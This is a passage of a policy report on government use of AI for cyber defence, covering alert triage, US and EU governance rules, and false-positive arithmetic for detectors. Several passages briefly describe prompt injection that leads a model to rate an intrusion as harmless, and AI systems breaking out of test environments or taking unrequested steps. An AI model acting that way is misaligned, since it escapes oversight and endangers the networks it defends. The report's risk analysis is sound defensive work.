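# Risks of error, overreliance and misuse when governments use AI in cyber operations

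## How governments use AI in cyber operations and what can go wrong

Governments conduct cyber operations to defend networks, investigate intrusions and, in the case of some military and intelligence bodies, attack networks. Most of the operations they describe publicly are defensive. A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's networks and handles alerts, which are warnings from detection tools that some activity may be malicious. Agencies use or are testing AI for this work, including models trained to pick out suspicious events, language models that read and write text, and AI agents that use software tools to carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

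People who authorise, run or audit an AI tool for cyber operations need to know whether it creates new risks for their agency. Governments have published many descriptions of their tools but few measurements, so the weight of each claim depends on whether it rests on a working deployment, a pilot or an official's expectation.

### One login, from collection to response

A hypothetical agency, the Licensing Office, has 10,000 staff and records about 100,000 logins a day. At 3 a.m. one day, someone signs in to a payroll officer's account with the correct password from a country where the Office has no staff.

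The first step is collection. The login system writes a log entry with the account, the time, the network address and the device, and other software copies the entry to a central store. This step needs no AI, but every later step depends on it, because a model cannot recover details that the log leaves out, such as the device.

A hand-written detection rule might raise an alert for every foreign login. A trained classifier instead learns from past events that people have labelled malicious or harmless, then scores each new event. An anomaly detector needs no labels, because it learns what is usual for an account or a network and scores departures from that. Neither score establishes that an attack has happened, since a payroll officer logging in from a holiday abroad may also be unusual. Someone at the Office still has to choose the score above which the tool raises an alert.

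An analyst then triages the alerts, sorting them into those to close and those to investigate. A second model may rank the queue, and a language-model assistant may collect the officer's earlier logins and leave dates and write a short summary with a suggested verdict. If the analyst decides to investigate the alert, they check what the account did after the login, such as which files it opened and whether it set up mail forwarding. An assistant can turn the analyst's questions into database queries and summarise the results. An AI agent can do more of the work by running a query, using the result to choose the next one, and reporting a finding at the end.

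The last step is response, such as blocking the account or isolating the laptop. A person may check the AI's output before the action (approval) or after it (monitoring). A response is automated when the system acts without prior human approval. How much the tool may do alone is a separate choice from what kind of AI it uses. For example, a crude rule can lock an account instantly, while a sophisticated agent may be allowed only to write a memo.

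### What public bodies have in use

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend the networks of civilian federal agencies, has the fullest public list of such uses, with eleven described on its website. The closest to the suspicious login case are two sets of alerting models. One works on log data and the other on traffic from Einstein, a system of sensors that monitors federal networks. In both cases, analysts receive terabytes of data a day. CISA calls hand-written alerts "common, but not comprehensive" and uses the models to refine existing alerts and raise new ones. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), an archived list from CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, gives the two tools separate names, although DHS (2024) had already said that CISA was merging them into a single entry, "Security Operation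 Center (SOC) Network Anomaly Detection". Other entries cover tools that help with forensic work after an incident, match threat reports from different feeds, analyse malicious software, and recommend courses of action to duty officers through a dashboard.

Only two of the eleven uses on CISA's page are at the "operation and maintenance" stage. Both are part of Automated Indicator Sharing, a service organisations use to exchange technical signs of an attack. One helps score how much confidence a shared indicator deserves. The other searches submissions for personal information and sends anything it flags to an analyst, who confirms or rejects the finding and redacts where necessary. CISA lists the other nine uses at the "initiation" stage, the start of a system's life cycle. The page is undated and may lag behind practice. Public inventories can also contain errors. GAO, the audit office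 of the US Congress, found that one of two cybersecurity uses in a DHS inventory was not AI.

CISA officials gave a more recent account in May 2026. According to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026), the agency had made "by far" its biggest gains from AI automation in security operations. Tammy Barbour, acting chief of application management, said the tools let analysts "do triage very fast" and concentrate on what matters. These officials ought to know how the tools perform in real use, but their testimony is thin. The article gives no figures for time saved, alerts closed or attacks missed, and it does not identify the tools. The officials were also speaking at an event named after UiPath, an automation vendor. Barbour said "we're still kind of in our infancy", and a colleague, Lauren Wind, thought government was in good shape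 on generative AI but still catching up with industry on agents.

HHS's *AI-assisted Pattern Detection* also describes a tool in operation at the US health department that produces alerts and reports on unusual patterns in system logs. Language-model assistants are harder to find in published cyber work. DHS has allowed its staff to use commercial chatbots for first drafts and for research on open sources, but that is general office use. The public record on more capable systems consists mostly of pilots. CISA has run one that used AI to find and fix software flaws, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the Agriculture Department's security chief told an audience in August 2026 that his staff were "starting to pilot some of the Mythos", an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.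 He also warned that nobody should give an agent access to everything. The intelligence agencies want to go further, and one chief information officer spoke of systems that respond to malicious activity within microseconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*.

Canada's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, wrote in its 2025–2026 annual report that AI was helping its staff analyse complex data and strengthen cyber defences. In an interview reproduced in Unpublished's *Canada Fighting “Billions” of Attacks a Day, Cyber Agency Says*, the agency said it uses machine learning to automate threat detection, spot anomalies in large data streams and speed up incident response. Its cyber centre responded to 3,216 incidents over the year. It identified 2,282 of these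 itself, and the affected organisations reported the rest. Much of the centre's work therefore depends on detection, but these totals do not measure how much of that detection AI did.

### The case for using it

The simplest argument for using AI to monitor networks is the volume of data. Suppose the Licensing Office has five analysts on each of three eight-hour shifts, and each alert takes ten minutes to review. Even without breaks, the fifteen analysts can review only 720 alerts a day. If the Office handles 100,000 logins a day, a detection rule that flags one in a hundred produces 1,000 alerts. Some will go unread whatever the Office does, so it is better to have a model rank them sensibly than to review them in order of arrival. The argument is stronger for terabytes of network traffic, which no team could read.

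Staff shortages make the problem worse. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an unnamed source described the people at CISA as "down resources" and without leadership. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, and the shortage is not universal, since Canada's agency added 337 employees in 2025–2026. Analysts also spend time on work that software could do. Research by Elastic found that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week pulling together data from separate tools, though Elastic is a security vendor that sells a remedy for this.

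The strongest argument in 2026 is the speed of attackers. In June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned that frontier models, the most capable AI systems available, had in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. By the end of November, Greig (2026) had reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA had dealt with intrusions at federal, state and local bodies in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of the work. Canadian officials had handled incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. If the payroll officer's login is the start of such an attack, an analyst who reaches the alert at nine o'clock is probably too late to stop it.

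US policy has moved the same way. In February, FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, 'empower CISOs'* reported that the acting federal chief information security officer was still identifying a "small set" of cyber uses to pilot. In June, an executive order required CISA to establish or expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). CISA must also help agencies, local authorities and bodies such as rural hospitals gain access to these tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Daniel Richard, a CIA official, had earlier argued in remarks covered by MeriTalk that agencies "have to go all in" because the time between an exploit's release and its use was shrinking. He added that a person must understand what the AI has found and how to respond to it.

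All this supports faster triage and response, but it does not settle how much of the speed has to come from AI. In its alert of 30 November, CISA said that the attackers' new tools do not change their tactics or the weaknesses they exploit, and it gave largely conventional advice. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* lists the measures: fewer systems exposed to the internet, quicker patches for dangerous flaws, login methods that resist phishing, and named staff with authority to contain an attack. An agency that has neglected these measures will gain less from a better detector than it hopes. A fast detector also brings little benefit if no one responds until morning, so the argument for speed easily becomes an argument for automated response, where mistakes do more harm.

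### Error, overreliance and misuse

An error is a wrong output from the tool. It can be a false positive, where the model flags a harmless event as malicious, such as a payroll officer logging in while she is on holiday. It can also be a false negative, where the model raises no alert about a malicious event, such as a thief connecting through a local address.

People over-rely on a tool when they accept its output more often than its accuracy justifies. Suppose the Office's assistant labels foreign logins as "travel" and is right nine times in ten. Analysts are over-relying on it if they close every such alert without checking the leave calendar, which would show which labels are wrong.

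Misuse is using a tool or its data, knowingly or carelessly, outside the purpose or authority for which the agency approved it. It can occur even when the tool works perfectly, as when a manager searches the login records to find out which employee has been talking to a journalist.

People made all three kinds of mistake before AI, so a claim that AI creates "new risk" can mean several things. One is that AI can fail in new ways. A language model reads text that attackers can write, so an intruder may plant a sentence in an email or a file name that leads the model to rate the intrusion as harmless. A hand-written rule that counts failed passwords cannot be misled this way. An AI agent may also pursue its goal through steps that nobody asked for. In August 2026, Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, pointed to episodes at three AI companies in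 which systems under cybersecurity testing broke out of their test environments. Those were company tests, not government deployments, but older alerting software did not behave this way.

The claim may instead mean that an old failure happens at a larger scale. A tired analyst misjudges alerts on one shift, while a badly trained model misjudges the same kind of login every time, in every office that runs it. Accounts that slowly collect more permissions than they need are also an old problem. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* reports that guidance from CISA and its partners includes this "privilege creep" among the risks of agents. An agent with excess permissions can use them at any hour and faster than a person would. Mathew was similarly concerned that an action by one autonomous system could spread across all of the roughly 600 organisations connected to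 one of the intelligence community's main networks.

The claim may also mean that an old failure becomes harder to notice. Analysts have always closed alerts they should have pursued, but they can usually explain why. When a model ranks an alert so low that nobody opens it, there may be nobody who can explain the decision. A missing fact can also be harder to notice in a fluent summary than in a messy log. The guidance on agents also warns of unclear or incomplete event records, which would prevent an investigator from reconstructing what the agent did. In its notice of the guidance, CISA advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to maintain strong oversight.

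The distinction affects which safeguards are needed. New kinds of failure require new tests, greater scale requires limits on how far one mistake can spread, and failures that are hard to notice require better records and regular checks of the alerts that the tool closed.

### Two false alarms from before the current tools

A fair comparison with AI must examine older methods just as closely. Two public false alarms in the United States show how those methods could fail even when no one was relying on an AI's judgment.

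In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found that someone had logged in from a Russian network address five months earlier. The state's fusion centre, an office where state and federal officials pool intelligence, reported that hackers had broken in from Russia and destroyed the pump. The report reached the press, which described the failure as perhaps the first destructive foreign cyber attack on an American utility.

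The login was real, but it was not an attack. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system, had connected during a family holiday in Russia because the district had asked him to look at some data. The log showed his username next to the Russian address. The FBI and DHS found no evidence of an intrusion. The failure was in the investigation. Officials linked an odd login to a broken pump, though the two events were five months apart, and issued their report before anyone had phoned Mimlitz.

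On 29 December 2016, DHS and the FBI published technical indicators, including network addresses, that they linked to Russian intelligence hackers, and urged organisations to search for them. Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, found that one of its laptops had contacted a listed address, and it alerted federal authorities. On 30 December, the *Washington Post*, citing US officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid.

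The laptop had no connection to the grid's control systems, and the newspaper corrected its story. Officials soon told the *Post* that an employee had set off the alert by checking his Yahoo email, and that the address also carried harmless traffic. Burlington Electric had done what the government asked. The agencies erred by releasing addresses with too little context to separate hostile use from ordinary use, and officials let a match be treated as an intrusion before anyone had investigated it.

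Both cases became famous because people got them wrong, so they cannot show how often human analysts make mistakes, but they do help to show what AI might change. An anomaly detector could have flagged Mimlitz's login in June 2011, before the pump broke, when a call to him would have settled the matter in minutes. But a language-model assistant given the login and the repair record together in November could have produced the same false account. At Burlington, the list produced one alert on one laptop, which a person could examine. An AI agent authorised to block every listed address could have cut staff off from a legitimate email service at every organisation that ran the agent, before anyone had checked what the address was.

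## Deciding which rules apply and who accepts the risk

Before an agency lets a tool rank its alerts or lock its accounts, an official has to work out which rules apply to the tool and who will be accountable for the risk. The main US rules are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. It replaced a 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, and applies to almost all of the executive branch. An agency's duties depend on how it uses a model, so the same software can be subject to few requirements in one office and many in another. Suppose that the Licensing Office is a US civilian agency.

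### Whether the memorandum covers the tool

M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a defence statute and adds guidance on how to read it. The definition covers all machine learning, including generative AI, and excludes no system for being too simple. It does exclude software that follows only human-written rules. The memorandum therefore covers the Office's classifier, anomaly detector and language-model assistant, but not its hand-written rule for flagging foreign logins. The same definition applies to tools bought from a vendor. If a product mixes rules and models, the memorandum's duties apply only to the functions that rely on AI.

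Officials can be wrong even about whether a use counts as AI, as the non-AI entry in the DHS inventory showed. According to GAO, DHS has since told the people who compile its inventory to consult officials with technical knowledge of each use.

The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines this as a system used for intelligence, for codes and ciphers related to national security, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon. The definition also includes systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, other than routine ones such as payroll, and systems that handle classified information under special procedures. The exemption depends on the system itself, regardless of who owns it or how sensitive the owner thinks the work is. A civilian agency may own a national security system, and the Defense Department runs many systems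 that don't meet the definition. The Office's login monitoring protects payroll and licensing records on an ordinary network, so the memorandum covers it.

Intelligence agencies have a separate exemption that depends on who uses the tool. The rules on high-impact AI do not bind any element of the intelligence community, even on an ordinary network, although OMB encourages these bodies to follow them. All of the CIA and the National Security Agency belongs to that community, but only the intelligence branches of the FBI and DHS do, so two offices in one department can face different rules for the same software. The Defense Department has a narrower exemption, which frees it from listing its individual uses of AI in an inventory. Its offices outside the intelligence community must still apply the high-impact rules to AI that is not part of a national security system.

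### Whether the use is high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified. Cyber defence often protects such information, so more of it may be high-impact than is first apparent.

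Most disputes will probably be about the words "a principal basis", for which OMB gives no numerical test. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the label just by adding an approval step. But a tool can be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact if the decision is really based on something else. The Office could check this by reading a sample of case files. If the files contain no evidence except the model's score, the score is the basis for the decision, whatever the written procedure requires.

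OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several matter for cyber work:

- detecting fraudulent use of government services, and controlling access to the IT systems through which people get benefits;
- decisions on federal employment, including dismissals and recommendations for disciplinary action;
- in law enforcement, digital forensics, the identification of suspects and cyber intrusions, such as hacking into a suspect's phone;
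- attack or active defence that could cause significant injury to people.

Ordinary threat detection is not on the list. One entry covers the security of "government facilities", but that phrase most naturally refers to buildings. Active defence usually means acting against an attacker's systems as well as protecting one's own. An agent that disables a hostile server would come under that entry if a hospital's equipment might depend on that server. If the only likely harm is lost data, the entry does not apply, though the general definition still might.

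The presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for an agency decision or action, which is already half of the general definition. An official can also rebut it by sending the agency's chief AI officer a written determination that the use does not meet the definition, with reasons. The chief AI officer must give OMB the determination on request and can reopen it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and the reasons for it, as far as law and policy allow.

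### Seven practices and a signature

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks. If the vendor will not share its model, the agency can send queries to the service and study the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it.
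3. Monitor the tool in use for harm and for changes in performance, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it, with training specific to the tool.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and accountability and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits significant harm.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
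7. Invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate, and use it.

The fifth practice does not require a person to approve every action. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, which makes waiting for approval impracticable. The agency must still decide how to oversee that mechanism and who is accountable for it. Automatically locking a stolen account overnight could fit the same reasoning. M-25-21 therefore mostly lets agencies choose between approving an action beforehand and monitoring it afterward.

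The official who accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool first examines the assessment and gives that official comments. OMB wants the official to be trained, accountable and at the lowest appropriate level, and it encourages agencies to choose someone who is responsible for the outcome of the work. For a tool that locks claimants out of their accounts, the head of benefit payments is a better choice than the head of security, because the payments team will have to deal with claimants who have not been paid.

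This signature is separate from the security authorisation that federal information systems also need. An official could have good evidence that the tool is secure against intruders without knowing how often it is wrong.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must track the certification centrally, let people opt in and out when possible, and follow the seven practices where practicable. OMB does not define "limited", so the Office should write an end date and a maximum number of accounts into the certification. Otherwise, a pilot that works tolerably well could continue for years.

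A chief AI officer can also waive one or more requirements for a particular tool. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. A shortage of staff to write the impact assessment would be a poor reason for a waiver, unless the delay threatened critical operations.

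A member of the public cannot enforce any of this because the memorandum creates no rights for people outside government. A claimant who loses access to an account must use the agency's appeal process or rely on other law.

### Three tools at the Licensing Office

The Office's alert-ranking model is AI and is not part of a national security system. When an analyst opens an alert, checks the logs and decides what to do, the rank affects the order of work but is not the principal basis for the decision. Alerts at the bottom of the queue are a harder case, because the Office receives 1,000 alerts a day, has time to review 720, and relies on the model to determine which 280 nobody opens. OMB recognises that AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action", and one missed intrusion could expose thousands of people's records.

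The more natural reading is still that the ranker is not high-impact, because OMB's long list includes other security work but not ordinary threat detection. Reasonable officials could disagree, so the Office should record its reasons. Other rules still require the Office to list the tool in its annual inventory and obtain the usual security authorisation. If staff later allow the model to close alerts or lock accounts, they will need to classify it again, because the earlier assessment will describe a different use.

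Now suppose that the Office pays a hardship benefit to people who have lost a licence through illness. A model monitors their online accounts and locks 200 a month as fraudulent, which stops payment until the claimant proves their identity. This use is high-impact, even if the Office's security team sees the model as a cyber tool. It detects fraud in a government service and controls access to a benefits system, both of which are on the presumed list. Each lock also rests on the model's output alone, and losing a month's income is a significant effect. If one lock in twenty is wrong, ten people a month will lose access to money they are owed, so the Office needs a fast appeal process.

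The remaining tool scores all 10,000 employees on the risk that they will steal or leak data, and each month it sends the twenty highest scores to investigators. If managers suspend people because of their scores, the use is high-impact, since employment and disciplinary decisions are on the list. The Office should treat the tool as high-impact even if investigators use the score only to choose whose records to examine and any discipline rests on what they find. Opening an investigation is itself a decision that affects an employee's privacy, and the score is the main reason for choosing those twenty people.

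OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* offers a partial parallel. It gives the federal personnel agency's view on how to classify common uses of AI in hiring, but leaves each agency responsible for its own determinations.

### How DHS has rebutted the presumption

DHS has often found that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition. In December 2024, under M-24-10, which had similar categories, DHS identified 39 uses that affected safety or rights and determined that another 27 did not, although they fell within the presumed categories. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that, in the January 2026 inventory, 51 active uses were high-impact, 108 were not, and 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". DHS had therefore set aside the presumption for nearly as many uses as it labelled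 high-impact. The rise from 27 to 46 does not prove that DHS had become more lenient, because the definition had changed and the inventory had grown.

DHS usually reasoned that the tool only supported a decision. For example, Palantir's ELITE helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS determined that it was not high-impact because its outputs were limited to address data in a standard format. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring to see". DHS's reasoning has some merit because officers still have much to decide after they receive an address, but the address also affects where they go and whom they find there. If supporting a decision is enough to avoid the high-impact label, an agency can exempt almost any tool whose output goes to a person before anyone acts.

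FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS made further changes to its inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline. DHS downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had reported about risk management. It also downgraded a visa database with facial recognition, explaining that officers used it as an advanced search tool. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, though DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. This change could exempt the reader from the seven practices if it meets the conditions for a pilot. But DHS also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

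The determinations that FedScoop describes concern immigration enforcement, travellers' identities and visa records, not tools for defending networks. FedScoop names only some of the 46, so the rest may include cyber tools. DHS would seldom need such a determination for ordinary threat detection, because it is not on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. DHS can label it "not high-impact" without rebutting a presumption.

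Just Security, a law and policy journal, had already criticised DHS's "narrow designation" of systems that affect rights or safety under the previous rules. The pattern may also extend beyond DHS. Four uses at the health department carried the stricter labels in 2024, but FedScoop found that the next inventory listed none of them as high-impact. An auditor would need to see the case files to judge whether each decision was right, because the public entries don't show enough about how staff use the tools.

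### National security systems since June 2026

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, used to govern AI in national security systems. An accompanying framework prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase does not name the framework but probably refers mainly to it.

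NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Both approval beforehand and monitoring afterward fit that definition, and the memorandum has no general rule that a person must approve an AI system's actions. It prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. Unlike M-25-21, it does not itself require an impact assessment, a signed acceptance of risk or a way to appeal.

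More detailed rules were supposed to follow. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems that was as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. A classified annex was due by the same date, and the security agencies had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review. These deadlines may not have been met. An official who runs such a system needs to see the actual policy, including any classified part, rather than rely on NSPM-11 alone.

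Agencies still have other rules to follow. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* requires cybersecurity protections for national security systems at least equal to those for other federal systems. These protections help secure an AI tool against intruders but do not show whether its verdicts are accurate. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September, defence software teams must have a person review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. The rule covers writing software, so it would apply to an AI-written patch for a login system but not to an agent that decides to block a login.

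The January 2023 edition of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, does not fill the gap for offensive tools. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, such as software that selects its own target networks. NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September 2026 without specifying whether the exclusion should remain, so a lawyer advising on an offensive tool must check the edition in force. The directive's scope was already under debate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating its definitions rather than replacing them.

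The exclusion also weakens OMB's assurance that other policies govern national security systems. OMB's M-25-21 cites three examples: a Defense Department strategy on responsible AI, ethical principles for the intelligence community, and Directive 3000.09. The directive sets the firmest requirements of the three, but its 2023 edition does not apply to cyber tools.

### How the European Union draws the line

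The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body is involved. If an agency also used such a system for ordinary policing, the Act would apply to that use. In the United States, by contrast, an intelligence agency is exempt from the high-impact rules even when it uses AI for routine office work.

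The Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Like M-25-21, the Act does not generally require a person to approve each action.

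These duties also don't apply to most ordinary cyber defence. Some safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A European Licensing Office could probably treat its alert ranker as not high-risk. The benefits tool would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. The insider-threat model probably would be too, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. EU law is therefore clearer than US law on employee scoring, but it has less immediate effect because the EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses to December 2027.

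### Whether the exemptions leave a gap

Critics of the US exemptions argue that the exemptions remove safeguards where people most need them. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, makes this case against NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. It objects that the memorandum requires agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how to do so. NSM-25's framework had given concrete steps. The insider-threat model shows the effect of an exemption. On the Licensing Office's ordinary network, an employee with a high score should get a human review and a chance to appeal. If the Office ran the same model as part of a classified system, M-25-21 would guarantee neither, although the employee could lose their job in the same way.

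The case for the exemptions rests on secrecy and speed. A public inventory could tell an adversary which networks an agency monitors and with what tools, and an appeal could reveal how a detector works. The administration also believes the earlier rules slow adoption. The White House accuses NSM-25 of burdening the use of AI with "ideological mandates" in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 adds that rivals are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. If attackers can move through a network in hours, a review that takes months may leave it undefended.

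These are good reasons for different rules, but not for exempting agencies from all seven practices. Secrecy is a reason to limit what an agency publishes and to hear some appeals in private. The agency can still test a detector, train its operators and have a cleared colleague review the impact assessment. Speed is a reason not to require approval for every action, but M-25-21 already allows automated action, and its waivers cover critical operations. Paperwork before deployment can still delay an urgently needed tool. Agencies could address this with short pilots and faster reviews.

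OMB (2024) left national security systems out of M-24-10, explaining that its legal authority did not extend to them and that they still needed appropriate management. An executive order had reserved the subject for a separate memorandum, which became NSM-25. NSM-25 has since been rescinded, so the size of the gap left by the exemption depends on what the replacement policy requires and how much of it is public. In the meantime, an exempt agency can adopt M-25-21's testing, independent review and signed acceptance of risk as internal rules.

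## Testing how often the tool is wrong

An official who accepts the risk of using a tool needs to know how many of its alerts will be false and how many attacks it will miss on the agency's own network. Vendors often quote an accuracy figure instead. Because nearly everything that happens on a network is harmless, a tool can have high accuracy even if most of its alerts are false or it misses most attacks.

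### Why most alerts are false

Logins are a small part of the 10 million events the Licensing Office records each day, which also include file openings, emails and network connections. Suppose 100 of these events are malicious. The base rate, which is the share of all events that are malicious, is then one in 100,000. The Office is considering a detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

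Each day the detector raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, because it flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless events. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 99 divided by 10,099, or about 1%. The Office's analysts can review 720 alerts a day, so if they picked at random they would reach about seven of the 99 real ones.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. For a base rate *b*, a catch rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*:

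precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, while precision is the share of alerts that are real. A buyer who confuses the two may take "0.1% false positives" to mean that nearly every alert is real, when in this case 99% are false. Accuracy is even less helpful. The detector judges 99.9% of events correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would score 99.999%.

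| Malicious events a day | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The detector would need a false-positive rate near 0.001%, a hundredth of the rate on offer, to raise as many true alerts as false ones. Even then, the share of alerts that are true would fall to 9% in a quieter period with ten malicious events a day.

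Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, two-thirds of alerts would be real if the detector caught all malicious activity, and 58% would be real if it caught only 70%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alerts would be real even if the detector caught everything. False alarms therefore limited the detector's usefulness far more than missed attacks did. Axelsson also doubted faster computers would help, since they would produce more harmless records without a matching rise in intrusions.

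A detector with 1% precision can still serve as a first filter if something else sorts its alerts before they reach a person. An event it flags is about a thousand times more likely to be malicious than an event picked at random. Agencies are now considering language-model assistants to sort the alerts.

### Why a vendor's figure may not carry over

A vendor measures its detector's false-positive rate on a network other than the buyer's. Suppose the Office copies its payroll files to a backup site every night, which looks much like theft. If no such job ran on the vendor's test network, the advertised rate leaves out the false alarms the backup will cause. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) present *CyberSOCEval*, a set of tests that Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike built for language models. They warn against reading its scores as predictions of performance in production, and they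 expect organisations to build test sets from their own data.

If an agency tests a tool on its own data, the labels may be wrong. Most events marked "harmless" in an archive were never investigated. If analysts missed an intrusion, a detector that catches it will appear to have raised a false alarm, and one that misses it will appear correct. Some events are ambiguous even when the testers know about the attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) checked 225 alerts from a recorded attack. For three of them, the logs also held a line with the opposite label that differed only in its time and process number. No tool could tell such lines apart without looking at the events around them.

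Networks also change. If the Office moves its email to a new provider, thousands of ordinary logins will look unusual, and a false-positive rate measured in January may be far too low by June. An old catch rate can also be too high once new attacks appear.

Few agencies have enough confirmed attacks to measure a detector's catch rate well. If the Office has records of 20 intrusions and the detector catches them all, its true catch rate could still be well below 100%. A detector that catches only 86% of intrusions would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. To show with similar confidence that the true rate is at least 99%, the Office would need about 300 attacks and no misses. False positives are much easier to measure because harmless events are plentiful. If the detector raises no false alert in 300,000 harmless events, which the Office logs in under an hour, its false-positive rate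 is probably below 0.001%.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares fixed rules with a language-model agent on six synthetic alerts, which are too few for a reliable comparison. The agent caught every alert that needed escalation, while the rules caught 75%. With only six alerts in total, 75% must mean three out of four, so the agent caught one more alert than the rules did.

Government listings don't fill these gaps. CISA lists *CodeScanAI*, an open-source tool that looks for flaws in code, but states on the tool's page that it does not attest to the tool's effectiveness. CISA also gives no error rates for its own alerting models in its public list of AI uses.

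An agency can still learn a lot from its false alerts. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. If half of the Office's false alerts come from the payroll backup, one exception would remove them. But the exception would also hide a thief who used the backup account, so the Office should make it as narrow as possible and then retest the detector.

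### How language-model assistants go wrong

A language-model assistant can go wrong when it chooses which records to look up, when it interprets them and when it writes its verdict.

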